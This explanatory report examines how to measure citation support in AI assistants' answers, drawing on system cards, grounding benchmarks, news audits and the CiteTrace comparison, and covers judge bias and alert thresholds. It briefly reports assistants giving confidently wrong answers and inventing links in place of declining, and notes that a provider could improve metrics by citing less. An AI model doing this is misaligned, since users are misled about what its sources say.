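Sampling and labelling answers takes a lot of work, so an organisation may hope to rely on published figures instead. Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of factual error, and Google DeepMind runs a public benchmark that tests whether answers stick to a supplied document. None of these measures is a support rate for a deployed product, meaning the share of claims in its users' answers that the cited sources support.

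### What the system cards report

Providers release a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, came out on 1 September. Citation support does not appear in any heading in its table of contents, but three of its tests are closely related.

For factual accuracy, Anthropic used AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model answers from memory, without web search. Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, calculated by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, with no credit for abstaining. The test can't measure citation support because the model has no sources to cite. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online version of part of an earlier Anthropic card, lists "wrong citations" among the errors that factual tests look for. That phrase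 can easily mislead, because the model took those tests without search too, so it can only refer to references recalled from memory.

Anthropic also reports a score for "input hallucination", which covers inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, tool outputs or earlier messages. Search results are tool outputs, so a model that misreports pages it finds should score badly. Mythos 5.1 did significantly better than earlier Claude models. The score is an average over about 4,100 simulated investigations in which another AI model looks for bad behaviour. It reflects severity as well as frequency, so readers can't convert it into a rate of failed citations.

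DRACO, Perplexity's benchmark of 100 research tasks adapted from users' queries, is the only one of the three that tests citations directly. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth of analysis, presentation and citation quality. Anthropic gave its models live web search and graded their final reports. It published only a combined score for each setting, so readers can't tell whether a gain came from better citations or better presentation.

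According to Aigazine, OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.2 system card that 0.8% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking were incorrect and that 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The prompts imitated real ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access did the grading. OpenAI has since released newer models, but the figures show how the same answers can look very reliable by claim and less so by response. The grader looked only for factual errors, so a correct claim would pass even if its citation didn't support it.

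Results from different cards may not be comparable. In August 2025, Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI says GPT-5 hallucinates less* (2025) reported OpenAI's figure of 9.6% incorrect claims for GPT-5, against 12.9% for GPT-4o. The later card listed 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking. The 9.6% and 1.1% figures are for different versions of GPT-5 and probably come from different tests, so the difference doesn't show how much the product improved.

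A provider can also guarantee that every quotation in a citation is real by having software copy it from the document instead of letting the model write it. The quotations can still be irrelevant or incomplete, and these problems accounted for most of Claude Opus 5's failures in the clinical study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

These published figures do not measure citation support in a deployed product. Showing that no provider publishes such a figure anywhere is much harder, because it would require searching the cards, developer documentation, help pages and research papers of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Perplexity and xAI. Anthropic's September card alone has more than 200 pages.

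### The providers' side

Some public claims about quality are too general to test. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes the model as state-of-the-art on browsing and credits it with "unmatched speed, accuracy, and judgment" in professional work. *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds* (The News) reports a more specific claim from Perplexity, that a Deep Research mode has 93.9% factual accuracy. But factual accuracy and citation support can differ widely, as they did in Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews.

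The same article reports that Google had earlier said it welcomed feedback on Gemini, and that OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working on hallucinations. Google challenged an outside audit more directly when it objected to the Oumi study.

Providers have sound reasons to be wary of a single headline figure. A test can be much harder than ordinary use. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that error rates on its most difficult safety prompts don't represent average traffic. It ran those tests without the safeguards that surround the model in the product, and it cautions against comparing scores across cards because the datasets and graders change. These tests concern harmful requests, but a citation rate would have the same problems. Published figures can also be wrong. Nineteen days after the card came out, OpenAI corrected its results on the HealthBench benchmark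 because the evaluation had been misconfigured.

The choice of judge can matter more than the choice of questions. Anthropic says that changing the judge on DRACO can move scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the order of the systems. The original paper used Gemini 3 Pro as its judge, but that model was no longer available, so Anthropic used a different one and warns readers not to compare its scores with the paper's.

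A provider could also improve a support rate by making its answers less useful. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main advantages and disadvantages of wind energy described in a report. A reply that wind energy is clean and renewable but "has some challenges too" is fully supported by the report but almost useless to the user.

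These are good arguments for publishing the method, the judge's error rates and a measure of completeness alongside the support rate, but weaker arguments for withholding the rate. A breakdown by language and market would also help. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, have asked AI developers to publish results regularly for each.

### FACTS Grounding and the FACTS suite

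FACTS began as a single test, FACTS Grounding, and is now a suite of four. The other three tests cover questions about images, questions that models answer from memory, and questions that need web search. Google DeepMind (2025) announced the suite on 9 December 2025 with scores for 15 models.

FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can write a long answer from a document without adding information. Hired writers wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words) in fields such as finance, medicine and law. The model receives the document, the request and an instruction to use nothing else. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, then separately check whether the document supports every claim that needs support. A single unsupported claim fails the whole response. The judges also fail vague responses, and the final score is the average of their pass rates.

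Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score in December, at 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly useful for understanding the test.

The judges are the weakest part of the test. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses, 252 rated as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Readers can calculate how many errors each judge made from the published precision, recall and accuracy. Version 2 of the test uses the same requests as version 1 but has new judges and gives them slightly different instructions.

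| Judge | Version | Grounded responses passed | Ungrounded responses caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 | 249 of 252 | 10 of 68 | 80.9% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 223 of 252 | 20 of 68 | 75.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 198 of 252 | 19 of 68 | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 210 of 252 | 33 of 68 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 183 of 252 | 46 of 68 | 71.6% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest overall accuracy of the judges in the table, but it missed 58 of the 68 ungrounded responses. It scored well because it passed nearly everything and most responses were grounded. The new judges catch far more failures but also reject more good responses, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

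On average, the two current judges pass about 78% of grounded responses and 42% of ungrounded ones. If these rates held for every model, a perfect model would score about 78% and one that never gave a grounded response would score about 42%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2% would then be close to the maximum, and its five-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro would mean a true difference of about 14 points. The rates can't be that uniform, since two of the 15 models scored below 42%, although some of their responses may have failed for vagueness. The published margins of about two points don't seem to account for the judges' errors. The leaderboard is reasonable evidence that one model is much better than another at staying within a document, but a score of 70% doesn't mean that 30% of responses contain an ungrounded claim.

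The overall FACTS score averages all four tests, so it can also rise when grounding declines. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro on grounding but came first overall, with 68.8% compared with 62.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its gains came from memory and search. Oumi found a similar pattern in AI Overviews after the move to Gemini 3.

FACTS Search doesn't grade citations, though it seems closer to testing grounded answers because every model uses the same live search engine. For a question about the month in 2017 when the European Medicines Agency gave a certain drug a special designation, another model checks the reply against the known answer, "October", so a correct reply passes whichever page it came from. People wrote 328 of the 1,884 questions, and software generated the rest from Wikipedia and Google's database of facts. Raters expected every answer to stay the same for five years,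 so the benchmark excludes most news, prices and opening hours.

The suite is well protected against contamination because part of each question set is private and the data-science platform Kaggle runs all the evaluations.

### Vectara, DeepResearch Bench and DRACO

Vectara, a company that sells tools for answering questions from documents, has run a public leaderboard since 2023. Models summarise documents, and Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, estimates how often the summaries contain something the document doesn't support. Vectara later replaced the documents with a larger and harder set, so rates from before and after the change are not comparable. As with FACTS Grounding, the main limitation is that the models don't search, choose among sources or attach citations.

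It also depends on one detector. Tamber, Bao and colleagues, a group of Vectara researchers and their collaborators, acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that current detection methods have limitations. They developed a second approach, in which a language model judges each output using examples that people have already labelled.

DeepResearch Bench contains the 100 research questions that Rao and colleagues used to test web addresses, and it includes a check that resembles a citation audit. The check pairs each statement in a report with the web address cited for it, retrieves the page and has a language model decide whether the page supports the statement. The check measures citation precision but not recall.

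The benchmark also scores the overall quality of reports, but a high score is a poor guide to how reliable the citations are. Rao and colleagues note that Gemini 2.5 Pro's research agent had a top quality score on the benchmark but the highest share of invented web addresses in their test. It gave 113 addresses per question, and OpenAI's agent gave 41. A long list of references may impress whoever grades the report, and few readers would check 113 links.

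DRACO's tasks are more realistic than DeepResearch Bench's because they come from real users' queries. But both benchmarks cover long research reports, so their results may not apply to the short answers most people get from a chatbot or search page.

The table summarises what each benchmark covers, together with two audits of news answers.

| Test | What it scores | Live search | Checks citations | Source of the questions | Who assigns the labels |
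|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Grounding | Whether every claim in a response is grounded in one document | No | No | Written for the test | Two models |
| FACTS Search | Whether a short answer is correct | Yes | No | Mostly generated by software | A model, using a known answer |
| Vectara | Unsupported content in summaries | No | No | Documents to summarise | A detection model |
| DeepResearch Bench | Report quality and citation support | Yes | Yes | 100 research questions | A model |
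| DRACO | Four aspects of a research report | Yes | As one aspect of four | Adapted from users' queries | A model, using experts' marking schemes |
| Tow Center, March 2025 | Whether a tool can identify an article | Yes | Only whether they identify the article | Extracts from news articles | Researchers |
| EBU and BBC, October 2025 | Five aspects of a news answer | Yes | As part of "sourcing" | Audiences' questions | Journalists |

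None of the five benchmarks combines live search, real users' questions and human labels for each citation. The TREC track has human labels for cited passages, but it uses a fixed collection of documents.

### Two news audits from 2025

News organisations have carried out some of the best-known audits, partly because AI answers can damage their reputations. The two audits below tested products that have since changed a great deal, so both are now historical.

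The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight search tools and published the results in Columbia Journalism Review on 6 March 2025 as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. The researchers picked ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an extract from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. This made 1,600 queries in all. The task should have been easy, because they chose extracts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results.

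When the tools couldn't identify the article, they usually gave wrong or speculative answers instead of declining to answer. The paid versions gave confidently wrong answers more often than the free ones. Some tools invented links. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company didn't guarantee an accurate citation.

This tested whether tools could identify a source, which differs from whether a source supports a claim. The researchers criticised tools for citing copies of an article on other websites. A copy deprives the publisher of credit and visitors, but it has the same text, so it would pass a support check. Few people paste an extract into a chatbot and ask where it came from, so the error rate on this task can't be used to estimate the error rate on ordinary questions.

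The larger audit, BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), used 30 news questions drawn from real audience questions. In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of fact from opinion, added editorial comment, and context. For each criterion, they could choose no issues, some issues, significant issues or "don't know". A companion BBC/EBU toolkit defines a significant issue as one that could materially mislead the user.

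The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of answers. The most common problem was sourcing, which had significant issues in 31% of answers. That sourcing rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the combined rate would have been about 18%, so the 31% figure doesn't represent any of the four products well.

The 31% counts whole answers, so one bad citation can be enough to include a long answer. It also covers answers that gave no sources and answers that made false or unverifiable statements about where their information came from, so it is not an unsupported rate. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, the answer attributed its information to a satirical Radio France programme but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of that information. An evaluator using separate labels would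 record both a wrong document and an unsuitable source.

Some of these errors may have come partly from the prompts, which all began, like Radio France's, by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. This helped the broadcasters see how assistants treated their journalism, but most users don't add such a request. The request may have led assistants to use unsuitable programmes as sources, or to name a broadcaster when the information came from somewhere else.

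The result is also limited because the 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, about 90 answers each, which makes them less informative than the same number of answers to different questions. Excluding sourcing issues, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup to 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" A different set of 30 questions could easily have changed the overall rate by several percentage points.

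The BBC had run a smaller study earlier, and between the two rounds the share of answers with significant issues in its own results fell from 51% to 37%. That suggests real improvement, although the method also changed. In July 2026, the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at a United Nations event. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures of 45% and 31% in its coverage. By then, the answers were about a year old and the products were running on new models.

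### Questions an organisation has to answer for itself

Public results are useful for drawing up a shortlist. A company that wants an assistant to answer from its own documents can start with models that do well on FACTS Grounding, and one that needs long research reports can look at the citation scores on DeepResearch Bench. An organisation still has to answer these questions with its own measurements:

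- **How often do citations support the claims in answers to its own users?** Support varies so much by subject that a rate from news questions or trending searches says little about questions on tax or medicines.
- **Does the rate hold in every language its users speak?** The EBU and BBC study covered 14 languages, but with the same 30 questions and only for news.
- **How many factual claims have no citation, and how many cited pages can't users open?** Benchmarks that supply the document leave out both problems.
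- **Has the rate changed since the last update?** A leaderboard usually tests a named model once, while a provider can change the product's search system, instructions or citation format without releasing a new model.
- **How often is the judge wrong on this material?** The FACTS judges' error rates may not carry over to a company's contracts or manuals.

The last question also applies to commercial grounding filters, which score answers automatically and need the same check against human labels.

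## Comparing providers

An organisation that measures its own assistant may also want to know whether another provider's would do better. Any difference in how the two are measured can look like a difference in quality, for example if the judge can open more of one provider's sources than the other's. The largest published comparison has several problems of this kind, which a new comparison should avoid.

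### Ten models on the same questions

Seo and colleagues built the CiteTrace dataset from Stack Exchange questions and released it in May 2026. Between 26 March and 9 April 2026, they sent the titles of 11,200 posts from 28 communities to ten models from five providers. Each model used its own provider's web search, and all ten received the same short instruction to search and answer accurately. The answers contained 1,271,046 citations, and the researchers could check 761,495 of them.

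A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, classified the questions, pages and citations. Its labels gave each citation three scores from 1 to 5:

- *Fit to intent* is how well the page's purpose suits what the person asked for. A page promoting a product scores 1 for a factual question but 3 for a comparison of alternatives.
- *Source suitability* is how well the type of publisher suits the page's subject. A personal blog scores 1 on medicine and 4 on everyday subjects such as cooking.
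- *Fidelity* is how well the page supports the text that cites it, from 5 for a supported claim to 1 for a claim that doesn't appear on the page.

A score of 1 or 2 is a failure. Overall, 5.1% of citations failed on fit, 27.1% on suitability and 30.6% on fidelity. The two ends of the possible range in the table are the rates if all unchecked citations were successes and if all were failures.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Suitability failures | Citations checked | Possible range, fidelity failures |
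|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 77% | 9.5–32.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 81% | 10.6–29.5% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 18.0% | 31.5% | 78% | 14.0–36.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 33.5% | 41% | 12.4–71.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.1% | 30.1% | 41% | 13.6–72.4% |
| Sonar | 34.1% | 30.0% | 69% | 23.5–54.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, non-reasoning | 40.5% | 24.8% | 49% | 19.9–70.7% |
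| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 69% | 29.3–60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 42.6% | 24.6% | 53% | 22.8–69.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 44.9% | 14.3% | 72% | 32.1–60.5% |

These results are from spring 2026 and should not guide a purchase now. The tested versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini dated from August 2025, and OpenAI had released newer models before the test began. It has since launched GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's *Web search tool* now lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 among the models that can search, and Google has also released newer models than the two in the table.

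GPT-5 and Claude Haiku had opposite strengths. GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, while Haiku took 12.8% and 31.8%. Seo and colleagues conclude that models trade fidelity against suitability, but the apparent trade-off comes from OpenAI's models and, to a lesser extent, xAI's. The models from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity had almost the same suitability failure rates (30.5 to 31.4% by provider), though their fidelity failure rates ranged from 12.9 to 31.9%. Perplexity's reasoning model had 16 percentage points fewer fidelity failures than its ordinary one and only 1.5 points more suitability failures, so a model can improve on fidelity without losing much on suitability.

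### What the judge could see

The judge's fidelity labels matched the majority view of three annotators on 90.5% of a sample of 200 citations (κ = 0.86). That is good for a small model, but the sample was too small to show whether the judge was harsher on some providers. It included only four citations per model, or eight per provider, that the judge had labelled "fabricated", meaning that the claim was absent from the page. Even if the annotators had agreed with all eight labels for a provider, up to 31% of that provider's "fabricated" labels could still have been wrong.

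One of the paper's examples suggests that the judge is biased against models that calculate. GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a US government page. The page's estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths give a survival rate of 99.4%. The judge labelled the sentence as fabricated, and the researchers confirmed the label by searching the page for phrases such as "99.4%". Under the "according to" test, which allows simple arithmetic, the page supports the figure. The judge may therefore favour models that stay close to a source's wording, as Claude Haiku did in another example.

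Long pages caused a different problem. The researchers told the judge to read the entire source, but the software kept at most 50,000 characters of each page and often seems to have kept far fewer. A claim supported only by the missing text would count as fabricated. On the first question in CiteTrace, at least seven cited pages have a recorded length of exactly 10,000 characters. In another example, Grok described the layers of YOLO, an image-recognition network, and cited a tutorial on it. The researchers searched 10,022 characters of the tutorial and did not find the word "convolutional", although YOLO is a convolutional network. The stored text probably ended before the description of the layers.

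The judge also checked each source separately, which penalises sentences that need two sources together. Instructing the judge to assess only the main claim reduced this problem, but a page cited for a secondary fact could still fail. This error is more likely to affect models that often cite several sources for one sentence.

The text that the judge compared with the cited page also differed by provider. For OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity, Seo and colleagues took the last two sentences before each citation marker. Anthropic and Google return structured citations, so for their models they used the passage linked to each source. If an answer gives the museum's opening date with one citation and then its visitor figure with another, the two-sentence rule would test the second source against both facts. This can't explain all of the differences between providers, because Google's models did much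 worse than Anthropic's despite the similar format, and Sonar Reasoning Pro did well under the two-sentence rule.

Seo and colleagues say that they took Claude's text from a field called "cited_text", but they seem to have used the text of the answer. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the field contains up to 150 characters quoted from the source, whereas the Claude passages in CiteTrace are often longer and paraphrase the page. If the researchers had used the field, Claude's low failure rate would be even more doubtful, because comparing a quotation with its source would almost guarantee a pass.

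The fidelity failure rate also leaves out some errors. A contradicted claim scores 3 and an exaggerated one scores 4, so both pass. Counting contradictions as failures would raise the overall rate from 30.6% to 31.7%, and counting exaggerations too would raise it to 38.8%.

### Are the failure rates lower bounds?

Seo and colleagues say that all of their rates are conservative lower bounds because the pages most likely to be bad were the hardest to fetch. They retrieved 58.3% of distinct addresses, which were far from a random sample. The software could not fetch 67.9% of forum pages and 55.0% of social media and blog pages, but only 19.6% of news pages.

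This argument is only partly right for suitability. Forums count as unsuitable in medicine, law and finance, but they get the top score for programming and pass in the other six subjects. The software also couldn't read PDFs, which together with office documents made up about a quarter of the citations it failed to fetch. Many of the missing PDFs were research papers and official documents, which usually count as suitable. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the missing PDFs make the suitability failure rate too high. The two errors affect the rate in opposite directions, and the net effect is unclear.

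The argument doesn't apply to fidelity, because a forum page can support a claim as well as any other page. Some errors make the fidelity failure rate too high. The software rejected a page only if it had fewer than 50 characters or matched one of 16 known blocking messages. For a Stack Exchange thread cited on the first question in CiteTrace, it saved 104 characters of text, almost certainly a blocking notice. At least 18 passages from Gemini and Grok models cited that thread, and the judge labelled all 18 as fabricated.

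The true bounds for fidelity failures, calculated as in the table, are 18.3% and 58.4%, assuming the existing labels are correct.

The same method shows which comparisons could depend on missing pages. Haiku's highest possible failure rate is 32.5%, and GPT-5's lowest possible rate is 29.3%. The ranges overlap so little that missing pages are very unlikely to explain the difference, although errors by the judge still could. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro are harder to compare because 59% of Gemini's citations went unchecked. About 15% of the citations from Google's two models had links that never opened, compared with 2 to 5% for the other models. Some of Google's links may have failed because its redirects expired, even though the sources were still available.

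### How much depends on the provider

Seo and colleagues report that differences between providers explain 88% of the variance in fidelity and 96% of the variance in each of the other two scores. These figures cover only the variation among the ten models' average scores, not the much larger variation among a single model's citations.

The paper's other figures show how much of the total variation in scores comes from differences between providers. The fidelity scores have a standard deviation of 1.73, so their total variation is 761,495 × 1.73², or about 2.28 million. Differences between providers account for 152,431 of this, or about 7%. The same calculation gives 4% for suitability and 0.3% for fit to intent. The provider is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular citation is sound.

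Grouping models by provider would explain some of the variance even if provider made no difference. Ten averages can differ in nine independent ways, and four of those are differences between the five pairs. Random pairs of equally weighted models would therefore explain 4 ÷ 9, or 44%, of the variance on average. The reported 88 to 96% is well above that, which is good evidence that two models from the same company tend to behave alike. But xAI's two entries were versions of one model with and without reasoning, and five companies are too few to predict how a sixth would perform.

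Seo and colleagues suggest that the providers' search systems explain most of the variance, but two models from one company also share training methods, a citation format and CiteTrace's rule for extracting text. The variance figures therefore aren't enough to identify the cause, and the researchers acknowledge that their design can't separate the effects of searching from those of writing. The two Perplexity models share a search system, yet their fidelity failure rates were 34.1% and 18.0%, so the choice of model can matter a great deal even within one provider.

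### Response-level exposure

Response-level exposure, the share of answers with at least one failed citation, depends on the failure rate, the number of citations per answer, and how failures cluster. The table's prediction assumes that failures are independent and that every answer has the average number of checked citations.

| Model | Fidelity failures | Checked citations per answer | Predicted exposure | Observed exposure |
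|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 5.3 | 50% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.1% | 12.7 | 83% | 62.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.0% | 7.2 | 92% | 64.8% |
| GPT-5 | 42.3% | 5.8 | 96% | 80.9% |

For Sonnet, the prediction is 1 − (1 − 0.131)^12.7, or about 83%. The observed figure was lower than predicted for all ten models.

Clustering could explain the whole gap. With an intraclass correlation of about 0.14, the beta-binomial model gives 63% for Sonnet, close to the observed value. That correlation is close to the 0.13 estimated earlier from Google's AI Overviews. Some of the clustering may come from the measurement method. Gemini 3.1 Pro cited the blocked Stack Exchange thread at least ten times in one answer, so one unreadable page produced at least ten "failures".

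Varying citation counts also lower exposure. Suppose half of Sonnet's answers had four citations and half had 21. Even if failures were independent, exposure would be about 43% in the first half and 95% in the second, averaging 69%. The actual distribution is probably less extreme, so both explanations likely contribute.

Unreadable pages can't explain the gap, because the average of 12.7 citations per answer already excludes them. However, failed citations to those pages aren't counted. Sonnet's answers had about 15 citations each when unchecked ones are included. If the unchecked citations failed at the same rate and clustered in the same way as the checked ones, the true exposure would be about 66%.

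The exposure figures also leave out answers with no checked citations, so they cover only 86,788 of the 112,000 answers. Sonar and Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost the same fidelity exposure, at 87.1% and 87.8%, but Sonar's figure covers about 10,700 answers and Gemini's only about 6,100. At least 5,600 questions must have had scored answers from both models, and comparing the models on those questions would have been fairer.

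Seo and colleagues say in their summary that up to 96% of "users" encounter a misleading citation. That figure is the share of answers from one Grok model, not of users, and it includes failures of suitability and fit. For fidelity alone, the share was 91.8%.

Sonnet and Haiku had similar failure rates, but Sonnet's exposure was much higher because it cited more than twice as many sources. A provider could reduce its exposure by citing fewer sources, which would not help readers. Reports should therefore show exposure alongside the failure rate and the number of citations per answer.

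### Designing a fair comparison

A fair comparison of two or more providers needs these precautions:

1. Send every provider the same questions, drawn from the organisation's own traffic.
2. Run the providers on the same days, in random order. In CiteTrace, the fidelity failure rate was 34.1% in the first eight days and 30.0% in the remaining seven, when 86% of the checked citations were collected. That shift is larger than the gap between several pairs of models.
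3. Fix the model version, search tool, location and instructions, and record them. CiteTrace used a version of Anthropic's search tool from March 2025, although the number of a newer version suggests that it dates from February 2026. With the newer version, Claude can filter search results before reading them. The evaluator should decide beforehand whether to use matching settings or the ones each provider recommends.
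4. Fetch every cited page in the same way and soon after the answer. Providers reveal different amounts of evidence. Anthropic, for example, encrypts the page text that its search returns, so an outsider can't read what Claude read. Giving the judge longer extracts from one provider than from another would be unfair.
5. Apply the same rules to all providers for splitting claims and matching them to citations.
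6. Hide the provider's name from the people and models that assign the labels. This includes converting citations to a common format and removing tags from web addresses, since links from OpenAI's models can contain "utm_source=openai".
7. Open a random sample of unread pages by hand for each provider, to see whether they fail more often than the pages the judge could read.

The report should show refusals, answers without citations and unverifiable citations beside each provider's failure rate. If only 60 of 100 questions get answers with citations from both providers, the direct comparison covers those 60, and the results for the other 40 need a separate line.

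### Comparing answers in pairs

When two providers answer the same questions, the evaluator can subtract one provider's failure rate from the other's for each question and average the differences. As with a fixed panel of queries, this removes some of the noise. If *n* is the number of questions, σ the standard deviation of the failure rate per answer, and *r* the correlation between the two providers' rates, the 95% margin for the average difference is:

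margin = 1.96 × σ × √[2(1 − *r*) ÷ *n*]

With 300 questions, a standard deviation of 0.15 and a correlation of 0.4:

- ignoring the pairs gives 1.96 × 0.15 × √(2 ÷ 300), or 2.4 points;
- using the pairs gives 1.96 × 0.15 × √(1.2 ÷ 300), or 1.9 points.

Without pairing, each provider would need 500 questions to reach the same precision. If the evaluator uses the bootstrap, it should resample whole questions, keeping both providers' answers to each one, or the benefit of pairing is lost. The calculation gives every answer equal weight, however many claims it contains, and assumes that the labels are correct.

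### When the judge is harsher on one provider

If a judge makes the same mistakes at the same rates for every provider, it distorts the size of the differences between them but usually preserves their order. If its error rates vary by provider, it can reverse the order. For example, it could rank provider B above a more faithful provider A if A often calculates figures from its sources, which the judge tends to reject, and B exaggerates in ways the judge tends to miss.

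| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| True unsupported rate | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Unsupported claims that the judge catches | 80% | 60% |
| Supported claims that the judge wrongly fails | 8% | 2% |
| Unsupported rate according to the judge | 15.2% | 10.1% |
| Corrected with each provider's own error rates | 10.0% | 14.0% |
| Corrected with the average error rates | 15.7% | 7.9% |

Provider A is four points better, but the judge scores it five points worse. Correcting both providers' scores with average error rates widens this false gap to almost eight points.

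Fiedler found such a reversal when comparing two models on the biology questions described earlier. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, rated Gemma 12.7 points less accurate. The 95% interval for that estimate, 7.9 to 17.3 points, excluded the true difference. The judge's Youden's *J* was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, which is close to guessing.

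Correcting both models with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind. Using separate error rates in the same formula gave an interval from 64 points behind to 53 ahead, too wide to be useful. The tuned prediction-powered method, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

A judge can also show a gap between two models that are almost equally accurate. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracy differed by 0.3 points, but with Mistral Large as the judge, Gemma appeared to be 4.6 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The estimated difference between the judge's *J* values for the two models was small enough to be chance. Similar *J* values are reassuring, but they don't prove that the comparison is sound.

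An evaluator should therefore label a separate calibration set for each provider and publish the judge's error rates for each, although this adds uncertainty. With 300 calibration items per provider, the tuned correction in the earlier example had a margin of 3.0 points for a single rate. The difference between two such rates would have a margin of about 4.2 points, or roughly 4.6 points including sampling error from the 300 paired questions. Unless the judge is very accurate, adding human labels will then improve the comparison more than adding questions.

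### When not to name a winner

Before collecting data, an organisation should decide how large a difference would justify changing provider. If the threshold is three points and the measured difference is two points, with a margin of error of 1.9, the difference is probably real but doesn't clearly justify a change. If the interval includes zero, the organisation should report that it found no clear difference, which doesn't prove that the providers are equally good.

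Comparing many models makes it more likely that one will appear better than another by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so about two pairs would appear to differ at the usual 95% level even if all ten were equally good. A simple correction for 45 comparisons would widen the 1.9-point margin to 3.1 points.

The evaluator should not name a winner if the order changes under another reasonable rule, such as giving half credit for partial support or counting unverifiable citations as failures. Nor should the evaluator name one if the judge's *J* is low for any provider, or if *J* clearly differs between providers and the calibration sets are too small to correct for the difference. In such cases, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

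The best provider can depend on the use. If CiteTrace's labels are correct, at least 57.6% of Haiku's checked citations passed on both fidelity and suitability, while at most 57.7% of GPT-5's did, so Haiku almost certainly did better on the two combined. A reader who wants official sources might still prefer GPT-5. A company can partly fix poor source selection itself, because Anthropic's search tool accepts a list of approved websites. The tool has no comparable setting to make a model represent those websites accurately, so a company that uses such a list should give more weight to fidelity.

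## What to alert on and where to set the threshold

After choosing a provider, an organisation still needs to know when the provider's citations go wrong. A *flag* marks a single answer that may contain a bad citation, so that software or a person can deal with it. An *alarm* goes off when the failure rate across many answers has changed. They need separate thresholds because a flag can be correct when the overall rate is normal, and the overall rate can rise by a fifth without any one answer looking unusual.

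### Which signals should interrupt someone

Site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's approach to running large online services, sorts monitoring output by how soon a person must act. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* distinguishes alerts, which need immediate action, from tickets, which can wait a few days, and logs, which nobody reads unless something else prompts them to. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems* calls an alert sent to someone's pager a *page*. For citations, a weekly report can take the place of logs.

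| Signal | How to detect it | Response to one case | Response to a sudden rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented or dead address | Software | Remove or replace the citation | Page |
| Quotation missing from its source | Software | Remove or replace the quotation | Page |
| Contradicted claim | Judge, then a person | Ticket | Page |
| Unsupported claim on a high-stakes topic | Judge, then a person | Page if it could cause harm, otherwise ticket | Page |
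| Overall unsupported rate | Weekly sample | – | Ticket |
| Citations per answer | Software | – | Weekly report |
| Share of unverifiable citations | Software | – | Weekly report |

The order reflects how reliably and easily each problem can be detected, as well as how much harm it does. A drug dose that the cited source contradicts is much worse than a dead link, but software can find dead links in every answer with few mistakes. A provider can also catch invented addresses by checking each cited address against its record of the pages the system retrieved, as *Who is the Agent to Blame?* does. Checking a quotation takes only a text search of the stored page.

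A sudden rise in invented web addresses needs a person's attention because it usually means something has broken. A single invented address rarely does, since software can remove it before the answer appears. Suppose a service displays 250 citations an hour and normally invents 1.5% of the addresses, or about four. If a fault raises the share to 10%, the count rises to 25, and the person on duty can know within the hour.

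Even one confirmed claim that could injure someone justifies a page, since other people may be getting the same answer. The last two signals in the table mainly help interpret the others. For example, if a system stops citing sources for its hardest claims, its citation failure rate falls, and only the number of citations per answer will show why.

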